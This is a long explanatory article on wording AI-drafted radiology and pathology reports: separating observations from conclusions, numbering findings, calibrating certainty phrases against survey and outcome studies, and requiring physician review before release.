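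Requiring the assistant to label every claim as an observation or an inference makes its reports easier to test. For example, a program can count how many disease names are labelled as observations. The labels also expose sentences that mix observation and inference. But they clutter a report for a referrer who wants an answer, and they make the classification of borderline terms such as "consolidation" look settled.

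Numbered links handle the skin fold case best. When the radiologist deletes finding 1, the software can flag every conclusion that cites it and block the report from being finalized until the radiologist has dealt with them. The links also show when a conclusion depends on the history. However, the finding an assistant cites may not be what led it to the conclusion, so someone still has to test the links. Also, a person who sees only the impression can't tell what the numbers refer to.

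That second drawback is serious because many referrers read only the impression. The Royal College calls the conclusion a key component of the report and advises writers to tailor it to the referrer. If the writer puts "patchy opacity" in the findings but only "pneumonia" in the impression, a referrer who reads only the impression gets the inference without the observation. The impression should therefore state the main observation before the diagnosis. This repeats a few words, but the Royal College objects only to unnecessary repetition.

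The best report format probably combines separate sections, numbered findings, and an impression that cites those numbers but also makes sense without them. The labels would appear on the radiologist's review screen, where they help with checking, but not in the signed report.

### The invented draft, rewritten

The original draft read "Patchy right lower lung opacity. Consolidation, new since the prior study. Pneumonia. No pneumothorax." For the rewrite, we also assume that the patient was upright, that the referring clinician asked about pneumonia, and that the assistant received a radiograph from March 2026 that shows the lung bases clearly.

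> **AI-generated draft. A named radiologist must review and approve it before release.**
>
> **Clinical details (from the referral):** Age 68. Fever and cough. Pneumonia?
>
> **Technique:** Single frontal chest radiograph, upright.
>
> **Earlier exam:** Chest radiograph, 14 March 2026.
>
> **Findings**
>
> 1. Patchy opacity in the right lower lung.
> 2. No pneumothorax seen.
>
> **Change since the earlier exam**
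>
> 3. The opacity in finding 1 is new. The earlier radiograph shows the same area clearly.
>
> **Impression**
>
> New patchy opacity in the right lower lung, probably pneumonia given the fever and cough (1, 3, clinical details). Atelectasis is less likely. A normal C-reactive protein would make pneumonia less likely. A single frontal view may not show which lobe is involved.

The revised draft omits "consolidation" because the original never described the uniform whitening that would support it. The review screen could prompt the radiologist to decide whether to restore the word. The revision also supports "new" with a date and a statement that the earlier image covered the area.

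The impression lists the fever and cough as reasons, so the clinician knows not to count them twice. The last two sentences cover what could change the diagnosis and what the image can't show. C-reactive protein is a blood marker of inflammation, so naming it is more useful than a general request for clinical correlation. Whether to write "probably", "likely" or a percentage is a separate problem.

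The rewrite keeps "no pneumothorax" because a missed pneumothorax can be dangerous, and the American College of Radiology lists it among the findings that may need urgent communication. Keeping it is debatable, since it doesn't bear directly on the question of pneumonia and the Royal College discourages irrelevant negatives. A statement about fluid around the lung would arguably be more relevant, because pneumonia can cause it. But the original draft doesn't mention fluid, so an editor can't add "no effusion" unless a person or program first checks the image.

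### Confidence scores and review before release

Even a well-organized draft can mislead a clinician who sees it before a radiologist has checked it. In early May 2026, the American College of Radiology's council approved a practice parameter for imaging AI that the College had developed with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). SIIM (2026) describes the parameter as an "operating manual" for deploying and governing AI in clinical work. The College's parameters normally take effect on October 1 of the year the council approves them.

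The preview copy of the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* advises against communicating or permanently storing AI output unless a physician or other qualified user has incorporated it into the normal reporting process. A qualified user must be a licensed practitioner who could interpret the images without the AI and can judge whether its output is valid. Under this advice, a drafting assistant should send its draft only to the radiologist's worklist. The preview copy has no adoption date, and the approved wording may differ.

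If a practice lets emergency doctors use unreviewed drafts at night to direct immediate care before the final report exists, those drafts are preliminary reports under the College's communication guidance. The practice should label and archive them because someone may have acted on them. It would still need a physician, because the College's definition of interpretation covers preliminary reports too.

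The preview copy encourages manufacturers to supply confidence scores or another measure of uncertainty where regulation allows. These are for the practices and physicians who use the software, and the document doesn't instruct radiologists to print them in the report or specify what a score should refer to. A single score for a whole draft would be nearly useless here. If the assistant assigns 0.95 confidence to the opacity and 0.60 to pneumonia, an overall score of 0.80 describes neither, so each numbered finding and each conclusion needs its own score.

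The preview copy also encourages manufacturers to disclose which images or text the model used. Radiologists could then check some statements without a score. For example, a radiologist who sees that the model received only one image can strike out "new since the prior study."

Practices may also monitor how often physicians override or modify AI output. The numbered layout would make those figures more informative. Suppose radiologists edit 60 of 200 drafts, changing a finding in 10 and only the impression in 50. The problems are then mostly in the assistant's inferences, which the developer couldn't tell from the 30% edit rate alone.

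The College plans to assess such monitoring directly through an accreditation program for facilities that use AI. The program builds on the parameter and will begin with 10 pilot sites in early 2027, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). The College also runs a registry, Assess-AI, that measures how well AI outputs agree with labels that a language model extracts from radiology reports (American College of Radiology, 2026). The registry currently covers specific tasks, such as detecting a pneumothorax or fluid around the lung. The same method would overstate a drafting assistant's accuracy, because the radiologist's report starts as the assistant's draft. If the assistant wrongly writes "no pneumothorax" and the radiologist overlooks the error, the registry would count the two as agreeing. To catch such errors, a practice would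 need some radiologists to read a sample of the images without seeing the draft.

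## Choosing words and probabilities for two kinds of uncertainty

"Possible opacity in the right lower lung" calls for another look at the lung with a side view or a CT scan. "Right lower lung opacity, possibly pneumonia" calls for evidence about the cause, such as results from a blood test or a sputum sample, because another radiograph would probably show the opacity again.

Radiologists can express doubt about what a finding is separately from doubt about whether it exists. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* (Zafar, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a report that presents a lesion near the pancreas as definite but its origin in the pancreas as only possible. Even when a lesion's existence is not in doubt, how a report describes it can affect whether the patient gets follow-up imaging. The paper cites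 a study by Rosenkrantz in which the likelihood of follow-up imaging was 75% after "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded" and 2% after "benign cyst".

### Combining the two doubts

Let *F* mean that the opacity is real and *D* that the patient has pneumonia. The probability of pneumonia is then

$$P(D)=P(F)\,P(D\mid F)+P(\text{not }F)\,P(D\mid \text{not }F)$$

Suppose the assistant gives the opacity in the invented case a probability of 0.9. Suppose also that, in a patient with a fever and a cough, the probability of pneumonia is 0.7 if the opacity is real and 0.1 if it isn't. The second probability isn't zero because early pneumonia may not show on a radiograph. The overall probability of pneumonia is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64.

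Without the fever and cough, the probability of the diagnosis might fall to 0.4 if the opacity is real and 0.03 if it isn't, which gives an overall probability of 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.03 ≈ 0.36. The probability of an opacity stays at 0.9 because the image hasn't changed. The draft should therefore describe the opacity in the same words and change only the impression. If an assistant switches to "possible opacity" when someone deletes the fever from its prompt, it is wrongly expressing doubt about the cause as doubt about the finding.

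The clinician can't decide what to do next from the total alone. Suppose a second feverish patient has a fainter opacity, with a 0.65 probability of being real, but its shape is very typical of pneumonia. The probability of pneumonia is 0.93 if the opacity is real and 0.10 if it isn't, so the total is again 0.64. If each patient has a further scan that settles only whether the opacity is real, there is a 90% chance that the first patient's probability of pneumonia will just rise from 0.64 to 0.70. The second patient's will either rise to 0.93 or fall to 0.10. The scan is far more useful for the second patient, but a clinician couldn't see this from a draft that gives only "64% pneumonia" for each.

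Developers can also use the formula to catch inconsistent probabilities. If an assistant assigns a probability of 0.6 to the opacity and 0.9 to pneumonia, the probability of pneumonia in a patient with no opacity must be at least 0.75, even if every patient with an opacity has pneumonia. Such a high probability is implausible for most patients, so the software should flag the draft.

The calculation is simplified because it takes *P(F)* from the pixels alone. Strictly, every term should reflect the history. In the earlier example of a faint patch, the fever and cough multiplied the odds of a real opacity by six. The same adjustment here would raise the probability of an opacity from 0.9 to 0.98 and that of pneumonia from 0.64 to 0.69, so the error is small. The error is much larger for the faint patch, where using the image-only probability of 0.31 for the opacity gives 0.29 for pneumonia,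 and using the history-adjusted 0.73 gives 0.54.

For faint findings, the assistant should calculate the probability of pneumonia from the adjusted figure but report the image-only figure for the opacity. Pneumonia will then look more probable than the opacity that suggested it, so the assistant has to state in the draft that the difference comes from the patient's history.

### Certainty lexicons and their readers

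The draft still needs a word for 0.64. Radiologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York have had a standard list of such words since 2009. *How sure are you, doctor?* (Panicek and Hricak, 2016) describes this lexicon, which the centre includes in every radiology report. The lexicon has five levels, from "consistent with" (above 90%) to "unlikely" (below 10%). Before the centre introduced it, radiologists used 38 different terms in prostate MRI reports to state how sure they were that a cancer had grown through the capsule around the gland, according to *US perspective* (Vargas, 2015).

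Surveys seem to conflict on whether people understand such terms in the same way. For *Radiologist Preferences, Agreement, and Variability in Phrases Used to Convey Diagnostic Certainty* (2019), Shinagare, Lacson and colleagues asked 239 radiologists at one academic hospital which of 16 phrases they preferred for each of six levels of certainty, and 142 replied. Only 45% chose the most popular phrase for complete confidence, "consistent with", and 31% chose the most popular phrase for high likelihood, "most likely". Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance, was 0.217.

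Lakhani, Sundaram and colleagues reversed the task in *How certain are radiologists*. They gave radiologists at a large teaching hospital 26 terms and asked them to place each on a five-point scale modelled on Panicek and Hricak's. The 54 who responded placed the terms fairly consistently. Both results can be right, because radiologists can disagree about whether to write "likely" or "probably" and still understand each other if the two words mean the same to everyone. A five-point scale also hides smaller differences, since a radiologist who takes "likely" to mean 70% and one who takes it to mean 80% would both choose level 4.

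Referring physicians matter more, because they act on the words. In *Communication in radiology*, da Silva, Mendes and colleagues (2022) asked 56 radiologists and 50 referring physicians at a cancer centre in São Paulo to rank ten terms from 1 (most against a diagnosis) to 10 (most in favour). Agreement was poor, with kappa values (another measure of agreement beyond chance) between 0.10 and 0.35, though the two groups' average ranks were mostly similar.

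| Term | Panicek and Hricak's lexicon | Lakhani and colleagues: mean level, 1–5 (standard deviation) | da Silva and colleagues: radiologists' mean rank | da Silva and colleagues: referring physicians' mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with | Above 90% | 4.60 (0.66) | 9.00 | 8.65 |
| Suspicious for | About 75% | 3.84 (0.43) | 8.20 | 7.44 |
| Probable, probably | About 75% | 3.70 (0.56) | 7.75 | 8.03 |
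| Possible, possibly | About 50% | 2.77 (0.61) | 6.93 | 7.79 |
| Less likely | About 25% | Not listed | 3.00 | 3.35 |
| Unlikely | Below 10% | 1.84 (0.37) | 2.66 | 2.85 |

The averages offer limited reassurance because individual readers ranked some terms almost anywhere on the scale, and a patient has only one radiologist and one or two referrers. In the middle of the table, the radiologists ranked "suspicious" well above "possible", whereas the referring physicians ranked "possible" slightly higher. A radiologist who chose "possible" to play down a diagnosis could therefore have had the opposite effect, although the questionnaire was presumably in Portuguese and readers may interpret the English words differently. "Unlikely" is a milder problem. The lexicon puts it below 10%, but the radiologists in Lakhani and colleagues' survey placed it closer to 25%.

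An assistant that learns from past reports will mostly learn the less reliable phrases. *Factors Impacting the Use of Terminology to Convey Diagnostic Certainty* found certainty phrases in 2,071 of 5,598 abdominal imaging reports from one academic centre. Only 119 of those 2,071 used "diagnostic of", "represents" or "unlikely", the three phrases that earlier research had found radiologists and referring providers interpret similarly. All three belong near the ends of the probability scale, so they don't help with a probability of 0.64.

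The best available solution is probably a short list of terms with their percentages printed in the report, as at Memorial Sloan Kettering. Such a list is easier to enforce on software than on radiologists, since a program can reject any hedge that isn't on it. The idea also seems popular with readers. In São Paulo, 86% of the referring physicians and 68% of the radiologists thought a standard lexicon was a great idea.

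"Consistent with" should not be on an assistant's list of terms for uncertainty. In radiology it can mean near certainty, but in ordinary English it means only that the findings don't rule the diagnosis out. A normal radiograph is consistent with early pneumonia in the ordinary sense. A language model has learned from both kinds of text and may use the phrase either way.

The percentages also leave gaps between the words. The 0.64 for pneumonia is slightly closer to 75% than to 50%, so the word is "probably". But if the probability of the opacity fell from 0.90 to 0.87, the probability of pneumonia would fall to 0.62 and the word would become "possibly". The software should store the number behind each word so a reviewer can see when different wording reflects a difference of two percentage points.

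### Rereading appendicitis reports without the scans

In a Bangkok study, *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the uncertainty in reports comes from the wording. They collected 983 CT reports on adults with suspected appendicitis, 393 of whom had it. One radiologist used the reports' impressions to classify them as negative, indeterminate or positive. Two others then read the full text of the 152 indeterminate reports, without the scans, and judged whether the radiologist who wrote each report had meant a likelihood of appendicitis below 10%, between 10% and 90%, or above 90%.

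| Category | Reports before rereading | Share with appendicitis | Reports after rereading | Share with appendicitis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 479 | 0.8% | 512 | 1.0% |
| Indeterminate | 152 | 35.5% | 119 | 44.5% |
| Positive | 352 | 95.2% | 352 | 95.2% |

The share of indeterminate reports fell from 15.5% to 12.0%. All 33 reports that changed category became negative, and judging from the counts, only one of those 33 patients had appendicitis. The rereaders had therefore recovered real negative readings that the original impressions had obscured. In one such impression, the radiologist wrote that appendicitis could not be excluded, but the rereaders inferred that the radiologist considered the appendix normal.

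The size of the improvement is less certain. The first radiologist was instructed to mark any unclear impression as indeterminate, so some of the 33 may reflect that caution rather than bad writing. The sorting rules also treated "likely" as positive and "probable" as indeterminate, although the radiologists in Lakhani and colleagues' survey rated "likely" and "probably" almost identically.

Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues suggest that imprecise wording may have led to unnecessary operations, because 61.3% of patients with indeterminate reports had surgery, compared with 3.1% of those with negative reports. But these figures use the categories after rereading, so the 61.3% covers only the 119 patients whose reports stayed indeterminate, many of whom did have appendicitis. The 33 patients reclassified from indeterminate to negative are among the 512 negatives, of whom only 16 had surgery.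 Vague wording could therefore have led to at most 16 operations among these 33 patients, and possibly far fewer.

The study also tried replacing the radiologists' wording with a rule based on the width of the appendix and three signs of inflammation. This made many more reports uncertain, 27.9% with a 7 mm threshold and 46.1% with a 6 mm threshold. With the 7 mm threshold, 76.2% of the "probable" cases had appendicitis, close to Panicek and Hricak's 75%, but only 19.4% of the "possible" cases did, far below their 50%. An assistant that took its categories from such a rule and its percentages from the lexicon would badly overstate the risk of appendicitis in the "possible" group.

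### Ranking 42 hedging phrases with language models

Developers who want to train on old reports need a number for each hedge in them. Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, produced such numbers for Lunguage++. This dataset is based on 1,473 chest radiograph reports and adds findings the reports leave unstated. They extracted the hedges from 2,066 hedged findings. Forty-two phrases occurred at least ten times, and the most common were "or", "likely" and "may".

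Four language models then compared the phrases two at a time. Each model saw a pair of report sentences with the finding masked and chose the one that expressed more certainty that the finding was present. Each model made 8,610 choices, ten for each of the 861 possible pairs of phrases.

TrueSkill, a rating method from competitive gaming, turned these choices into scores. A phrase gains points when a model judges it more certain than the phrase it is paired with, and gains more if that other phrase is highly rated. "Most likely" scored highest, at 43.44, and "less likely" scored lowest, at 7.07.

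To convert scores into probabilities, two radiologists read ten example sentences for each of those two phrases and estimated how likely the finding was. Their averages were 0.839 for "most likely" and 0.170 for "less likely". Rabaey and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, through the two points:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.089(\mu-24.89)}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the TrueSkill score. A phrase with a score of 30 gets a probability of 0.61. Each new sentence is compared separately with the ranked phrases, so "probably pneumonia given patient history" can get a different probability from "probably pneumonia".

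Six clinicians (two radiologists, two general practitioners, an internist and an oncologist) checked the ranking on 50 pairs of phrases. They agreed with it on 78% of pairs on average, and individual clinicians ranged from 66% to 86%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the language models order hedges roughly as clinicians do. The method costs about five cents a sentence, which is cheap enough for a moderate number of reports.

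However, the method doesn't separate doubt about the image from doubt about the diagnosis. It scores how much certainty a sentence expresses that a finding is present, and "finding" covers both opacities and pneumonia. With the finding masked, the models can't determine which kind of doubt "possible" expresses. The dataset suggests that radiologists hedge some findings much more often than others. They hedged 214 of 439 mentions of pneumonia but only 11 of 908 mentions of pneumothorax, most of which were negative. A developer could keep the two kinds of doubt separate by labelling each claim as an observation or a conclusion before scoring the hedge.

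"Or" is also unusual on the list because "pneumonia or atelectasis" may be almost certain as a whole even though neither diagnosis is. If the assistant converts the phrase to one probability, it needs to record whether that probability applies to the pair or to each diagnosis.

### From ranked phrases to patient outcomes

A ranking of phrases shows that "most likely" sounds more certain than "possible", but not how often the patients had the disease. Suppose three phrases get probabilities of 0.84, 0.50 and 0.17, but the diagnoses prove correct in 60%, 30% and 5% of cases. The phrases are in the right order, but every probability is too high. The two anchor values in Lunguage++ can't reveal this error, because they record how two radiologists read the sentences, not whether the patients had the disease.

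Some evidence that appears to concern outcomes has the same limitation. Vargas reports that the Memorial Sloan Kettering lexicon achieved an area under the curve of 0.85 for cancer growing through the prostate capsule, meaning that a patient with such growth would get a higher certainty rating than a patient without it about 85% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure would be the same whether "possible" meant 20% or 60%, as long as the terms stayed in the same order.

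*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) compared certainty phrases in chest radiograph reports with the findings of later CT reports. The study used 2,662 pairs of reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, treating the radiograph reports as predictions and the more detailed CT reports as the correct answers. A language model extracted each condition and its certainty phrase from the text.

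Wang and colleagues represented "likely" as a spread of probabilities, based on a survey of radiologists, rather than as a single number. If 40% of that spread fell between 0.7 and 0.8, each use of "likely" would count as 0.4 of a statement in that range. They could then compute calibration error much as they would for ordinary probabilities.

Radiologists were underconfident when they used words such as "possibly" and overconfident when they used words such as "likely". They tended to be underconfident about atelectasis and overconfident about infection, and the patterns differed between individual radiologists. Wang and colleagues calculated which word substitutions would reduce the error. For fluid in the lungs, for example, they found that some uses of "present" and "likely" should be replaced with "may". The substitutions lowered the calibration error on reports held back for testing.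 Nobody has shown that radiologists would or could follow such advice, but software can make the substitutions automatically.

There are two reasons for caution. Doctors tend to order a CT scan when a radiograph leaves a question open, so these patients probably differ from other patients who have radiographs. CT is also a better check on observations than on conclusions, because it can show whether an opacity is real but often can't prove that infection caused it. A developer who repeats the study should first use CT to score the opacity, then use laboratory results and the patient's clinical course to score the diagnosis among patients whose opacity was real.

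The frequency of a disease also affects what a phrase means. In *Diagnostic accuracy of initial chest radiograph compared to SARS-CoV-2 PCR*, 60% of the tested patients whose radiographs radiologists had reported as "classic/probable COVID-19" had a positive swab, compared with 17% of those with normal reports. About 40% of the patients tested within three days of the radiograph had the virus. If only 5% had it, the same wording would be right about 12% of the time, given the study's sensitivity of 61% and specificity of 76%. An assistant whose wording is well calibrated during an outbreak would therefore need recalibration afterwards, even if it read the images equally well.

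A model's numerical probabilities may be no better calibrated than its phrases, even though numbers look more precise. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o science exam questions, its calibration error was 0.18 when it gave numerical probabilities and 0.07 when it chose from a fixed set of phrases with probabilities attached. GPT-4o is a 2024 model and the questions had no images, so a developer would have to repeat the comparison on radiology drafts.

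### Evasive hedges and the word "seen"

Most radiologists who complain about hedging do not object to honest doubt. In *The rules of actionable reporting*, McCoubrie (2026) distinguishes appropriate statements of uncertainty from evasive ones meant to avoid commitment. McCoubrie prefers to explain the doubt in the conclusion, in the ordinary language a radiologist would use when talking to the referrer. Brady (2018) passes on similar advice in *Radiology reporting*: "Get off the fence or explain why you are on it".

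"Pneumonia cannot be excluded" is evasive because it is true of almost any radiograph and gives no reason. "Probably pneumonia given the fever and cough; a normal C-reactive protein would make it less likely" is just as uncertain, but it shows the clinician the source of the doubt and how to reduce it.

Removing hedges doesn't necessarily improve a report. After Zafar and colleagues taught radiologists at a hospital in Karachi about certainty phrases, the share of those phrases that expressed high certainty rose from 28% to 46% over three small samples of reports. Nobody checked whether the more confident statements were correct. A developer who rewards a model for using fewer hedges could make the same mistake across many more reports.

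Writers on report style also object to "is seen", "is noted" and "identified". McCoubrie recommends leaving out such terms of perception because they add words without information. Brady objects that "no fracture identified" may suggest that the radiologist didn't look very hard. *Are clinically unimportant findings qualified as benign in lumbar spine imaging reports?* reports that the group containing "not shown", "seen" and "identified" was the most common kind of uncertain wording in the lumbar spine reports it covered, with 221 uses. So some readers will skip over these words and others will take them as a sign of doubt, and either is a good reason for a radiologist to drop them.

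When a radiologist writes "right lower lung opacity", the reader can assume that the radiologist saw it. But the same words from an assistant might come from the current image or an earlier report in the prompt, or might just be a phrase it often uses. A word that reliably identified the source would therefore seem worth including.

"Seen" can't serve that purpose, because the model can produce it as a stock phrase. Readers used to treating the word as filler would have no reason to notice its new meaning.

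The software should instead supply the source, because it has a record of the inputs the model received. It can attach "current image", "referral" or "radiograph of 14 March 2026" to a claim on the review screen, and can reject a source that the model never received. Such a label doesn't prove that the model used the image, which takes a separate test. In the report, the wording can name the exam where this affects the meaning. The rewritten draft of the invented case used "No pneumothorax seen", but "No pneumothorax on this upright radiograph" is better, because the patient's position affects how much the clinician can rely on the negative finding.

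### Recommended wording

The table below uses Memorial Sloan Kettering's percentages, with two changes. "Almost certainly" replaces "consistent with", although none of the surveys above tested how readers understand the new phrase. Observations get only two levels, because a reviewer can check the image directly. The draft states an observation plainly at 0.9 or above and calls it "possible" below that. Observations that the assistant considers less likely than not could appear on the review screen instead of in the draft. The examples apply to radiology, since pathologists have their own stock phrases.

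| Type of statement | Recommended wording | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Clear observation | Patchy opacity in the right lower lung. | An apparent opacity is noted. |
| Doubtful observation | Possible opacity in the right lower lung; overlapping soft tissue could look the same. A lateral view may settle this. | Possible pneumonia. |
| Negative, suitable image | No pneumothorax on this upright radiograph. | No definite pneumothorax identified. |
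| Negative, limited image | No pneumothorax on this radiograph taken lying down, which can miss a small one. | No pneumothorax. |
| Area the assistant did not check | Left lung base not assessed: outside the image. | Left lung base grossly normal. |
| Comparison | New since the radiograph of 14 March 2026. | New. |
| Conclusion, above 90% | Right lower lung opacity, almost certainly pneumonia given [the evidence]. | Findings consistent with pneumonia. |
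| Conclusion, about 75% | Right lower lung opacity, probably pneumonia given the fever and cough. | Pneumonia. |
| Conclusion, about 50% | Right lower lung opacity, possibly pneumonia (about 50%). A C-reactive protein test may help. | Pneumonia not excluded. Clinical correlation advised. |
| Alternative, about 25% | Atelectasis is less likely (about 25%). | Atelectasis cannot be excluded. |
| Doubt about both the opacity and its cause | Possible opacity in the right lower lung. If real, it is probably pneumonia given the fever and cough. | Possible right lower lung pneumonia. |

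## Separating description from diagnosis in pathology reports

The wording rules for radiology are written for reports that have a place for observations, but in pathology reports that place is often empty. A pathologist may spend ten minutes at the microscope and then sign a report whose only words about the tissue are "acute appendicitis". If an assistant drafts the same two words, the reviewing pathologist gets a conclusion and has to find the evidence for it.

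### The parts of a pathology report

Laboratory staff describe a specimen when it arrives, choose the parts to examine, set them in wax, cut thin sections and stain them on glass slides. The standard stain, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), colours cell nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink. A scanner can copy the slide as a whole-slide image for an assistant to read. The table sorts the usual parts of a pathology report, as listed in the College of American Pathologists' patient guide, *How to Read Pathology Report*.

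| Part | Contents | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and specimen | Identity, clinical information, body site and procedure | Context |
| Gross description | Size, colour and number of the pieces, and which ones went under the microscope | Observation by eye |
| Microscopic description | How the cells and tissue look compared with normal | Observation |
| Diagnosis | The disease and, for most cancers, a grade | Conclusion |
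| Synoptic report | For a cancer removed by surgery, a table of essential items | Mixed |
| Comment | Reasons for doubt and suggested tests | Mixed |

Pathologists always examine the tissue under the microscope, according to the College, but the final report may not include a written microscopic description. MyPathologyReport's *How to Read the Microscopic Description Section of your Pathology Report* explains that some simple biopsy reports have only a diagnosis line. The University of Pittsburgh's *Appropriate format of diagnostic line*, a set of instructions for neuropathology reports, supplies a "canned" sentence for pathologists who write no comment: "Microscopic examination substantiates the diagnosis indicated above." The pathologist's signature supports that sentence by attesting to a personal review of the specimen or slides. In an assistant's draft the sentence would be worthless,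 because software can print it whether or not the diagnosis is right.

A description lets another pathologist reconstruct, months or years later, what the first one saw. A pathologist checking an assistant's draft needs the same help, so the assistant should always write a description for the review screen and mark each feature on the slide, even if the department leaves the description out of the signed report. Pathologists do have reasons for being brief. A contributor to The Pathologist recalls colleagues joking that long descriptions took too much time and gave lawyers more to use, and clinicians complaining that they couldn't find the diagnosis.

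The synoptic report supplies some of the missing detail. Under the rules in the College of American Pathologists' *Cancer Protocols Frequently Asked Questions*, each item appears with its answer, as in "Histologic type: Invasive lobular carcinoma", and all the required items appear together. But for accreditation, the College requires this format only for the definitive operation to remove a primary cancer. It exempts diagnostic biopsies, which is unfortunate for anyone checking an assistant, because pathologists often first diagnose a cancer from a biopsy.

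Even a complete checklist mixes observations with conclusions. In a sample thyroid report from the College of American Pathologists' *Definition of Synoptic Reporting* (2018), "Tumor Size: 2.3 cm" is a measurement, while "Papillary carcinoma" is a conclusion drawn from features the table doesn't list. The sample also includes "Lymphatic Invasion: Equivocal", which could mean that the pathologist couldn't tell whether a cluster of cells was tumour, or whether the space around tumour cells was a vessel. An assistant may use "equivocal" or "cannot be determined", which the College also allows, but it should explain why in a note.

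An assistant should leave the patient's overall cancer stage blank. According to a staging manual that the College quotes, only the managing physician can assign it, because only that physician routinely has the imaging, surgical and examination findings as well as the pathology. The assistant can still propose the part of the stage that the tissue supports, such as "pT2" for the primary tumour.

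### What a stained slide cannot settle alone

The UK's Royal College of Pathologists publishes "tissue pathways", which set out good practice for specimens from patients without cancer. *Tissue pathways for liver biopsies for the investigation of medical disease* (Wyatt, Hubscher and Bellamy, 2014) sets the minimum for every biopsy of diffuse liver disease as H&E sections from at least two depths plus a panel of special stains. The panel shows the tissue's architecture and screens for metabolic diseases such as haemochromatosis, or iron overload. An audit template from the College cites a third edition from 2020, so some details may have changed.

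An assistant that has seen only the H&E slide can't support the statement "no excess iron". The Pittsburgh instructions require a list of stains at the bottom of each report, so software can reject any claim that depends on an iron stain if none is listed.

A needle biopsy also samples very little of the liver. Wyatt and colleagues cite evidence that a core shorter than 25 mm, or with fewer than 11 portal tracts (the channels that carry the liver's vessels and bile ducts), makes disease stage harder to assess reliably. Six tracts are generally enough for routine diagnosis. A core with eight could therefore be enough to name the disease but too small to judge how far scarring has progressed. The assistant should attach the limitation only to the claim about scarring.

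The slide shows only part of the core. Laboratories cut these liver sections 3 micrometres thick, so a core 1 mm thick could yield more than 300. Proctor explains in *What is histopathology* that a precise diagnosis may require deeper sections, more of the specimen, or tests of its molecular composition.

A diagnosis may also depend on the patient's history. Interpreting a biopsy from a transplanted liver, for example, usually requires talking with the transplant team and comparing the biopsy with earlier ones. *What factors influence cellular pathologists' confidence in case reporting?* lists missing clinical information and inadequate material among the reasons pathologists can't reach a firm diagnosis. The draft should name the cause of the doubt, because a phone call may supply missing information, but inadequate material may require another biopsy.

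### An invented lung biopsy

A 71-year-old who had colon cancer removed in 2022 has a new 2 cm nodule in the right lung, and a radiologist takes one needle core from it. The assistant receives an H&E slide, the specimen label and the request form. It drafts one line:

> Lung, right lower lobe, needle biopsy: Metastatic colorectal adenocarcinoma.

This may well be right, but a reviewer can't see how the assistant got there. The claims behind the line, including an observation that the assistant left out, have different support:

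| Claim | Support | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|
| Lung, right lower lobe, needle biopsy | Specimen label | Context statement |
| Irregular glands lined by tall cells with dark, crowded nuclei; dead cells inside several glands | Marked areas of the slide | Observation |
| Adenocarcinoma (a cancer that forms glands) | The abnormal glands | Conclusion |
| Spread from the colon | The look of the glands, and the history | Conclusion that needs further testing |

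Cancers that start in the lung can form similar glands. A pathologist would normally tell them apart with immunostains, which use antibodies to colour cells that contain a particular protein. Most lung adenocarcinomas stain for TTF-1 and CK7, and most colorectal ones for CK20 and CDX2. There are exceptions, so the pathologist would also compare the core with slides of the 2022 tumour. If the stains pointed to the lung, the laboratory might then run molecular tests that guide lung cancer treatment.

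"Needs further testing" isn't a level of certainty. The assistant might put the probability of a colon origin at 80% before the stains, and a pathologist might still put it at 80% after unhelpful ones. Before the stains, the oncologist has a good reason to wait for the result. Afterwards, waiting achieves nothing. The draft therefore needs a separate field for missing tests:

A pathology report drafted by an AI assistant can separate description from diagnosis by numbering the microscopic findings and citing those numbers in the diagnosis. Consider a draft report on a needle biopsy, labelled as coming from the right lower lobe of the lung. The request form states that the patient is 71, has a new 2 cm nodule and had colon cancer removed in 2022. The microscopic description lists (1) irregular glands lined by tall cells with dark, crowded nuclei and (2) dead cells and debris inside several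 glands. The diagnosis is adenocarcinoma (1, 2). Its origin is not yet established but is probably the colon, given the history (1, 2, clinical details). A separate section lists the further testing needed, which is staining for TTF-1, CK7, CK20 and CDX2 and comparison with the 2022 tumour. Another section records that the sample was limited to one core and one H&E section. The draft is marked as AI-generated, and a named pathologist must review and approve it before release.

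The diagnosis includes the doubt about the origin because some clinicians read only the diagnosis. Without the history of colon cancer, only "probably colon" should change. The draft has no gross description because the assistant never saw the core. The software should copy one from the laboratory's record.

### What readers think the phrases mean

Signed pathology reports often express uncertainty. Lindley, Gillies and Hassell (2014), in *Communicating diagnostic uncertainty in surgical pathology reports*, found expressions of uncertainty in 35% of 1,500 reports. They also asked 76 physicians at tumour boards, the meetings where specialists discuss cancer patients, to put percentages on such phrases, and the answers varied widely.

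Three other surveys give figures for individual phrases. Galloway and Taiyeb (2011), in *The Interpretation of Phrases Used to Describe Uncertainty in Pathology Reports*, collected percentages from 203 people in the UK (89 pathologists, 41 other doctors and 73 medical students). Jaber, Ammar and Sughayer (2024), in *Communicating uncertainty in pathology reports*, asked 7 pathologists and 29 clinicians at a cancer centre in Amman to score phrases from 1 to 10. Prieto, Vollmer and Shea (2022), in *Use of modifying phrases in surgical pathology reports*, asked 160 physicians at one institution to score six phrases on a similar scale, then proposed percentage ranges for a shorter list.

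| Phrase | Galloway and Taiyeb: pathologists' median | Galloway and Taiyeb: standard deviation, all doctors (percentage points) | Jaber and colleagues: mean score, pathologists / clinicians | Prieto and colleagues: proposed range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic of | 98.4% | 5.2 | Not asked | 95% or more |
| Consistent with | Not asked | Not asked | 8.83 / 9.38 | Above 75% |
| In keeping with | 82.1% | 16.1 | Not asked | None |
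| Probably | 75.6% | 13.2 | Not asked | None |
| Compatible with | 74.3% | 17.5 | 7.83 / 9.07 | None |
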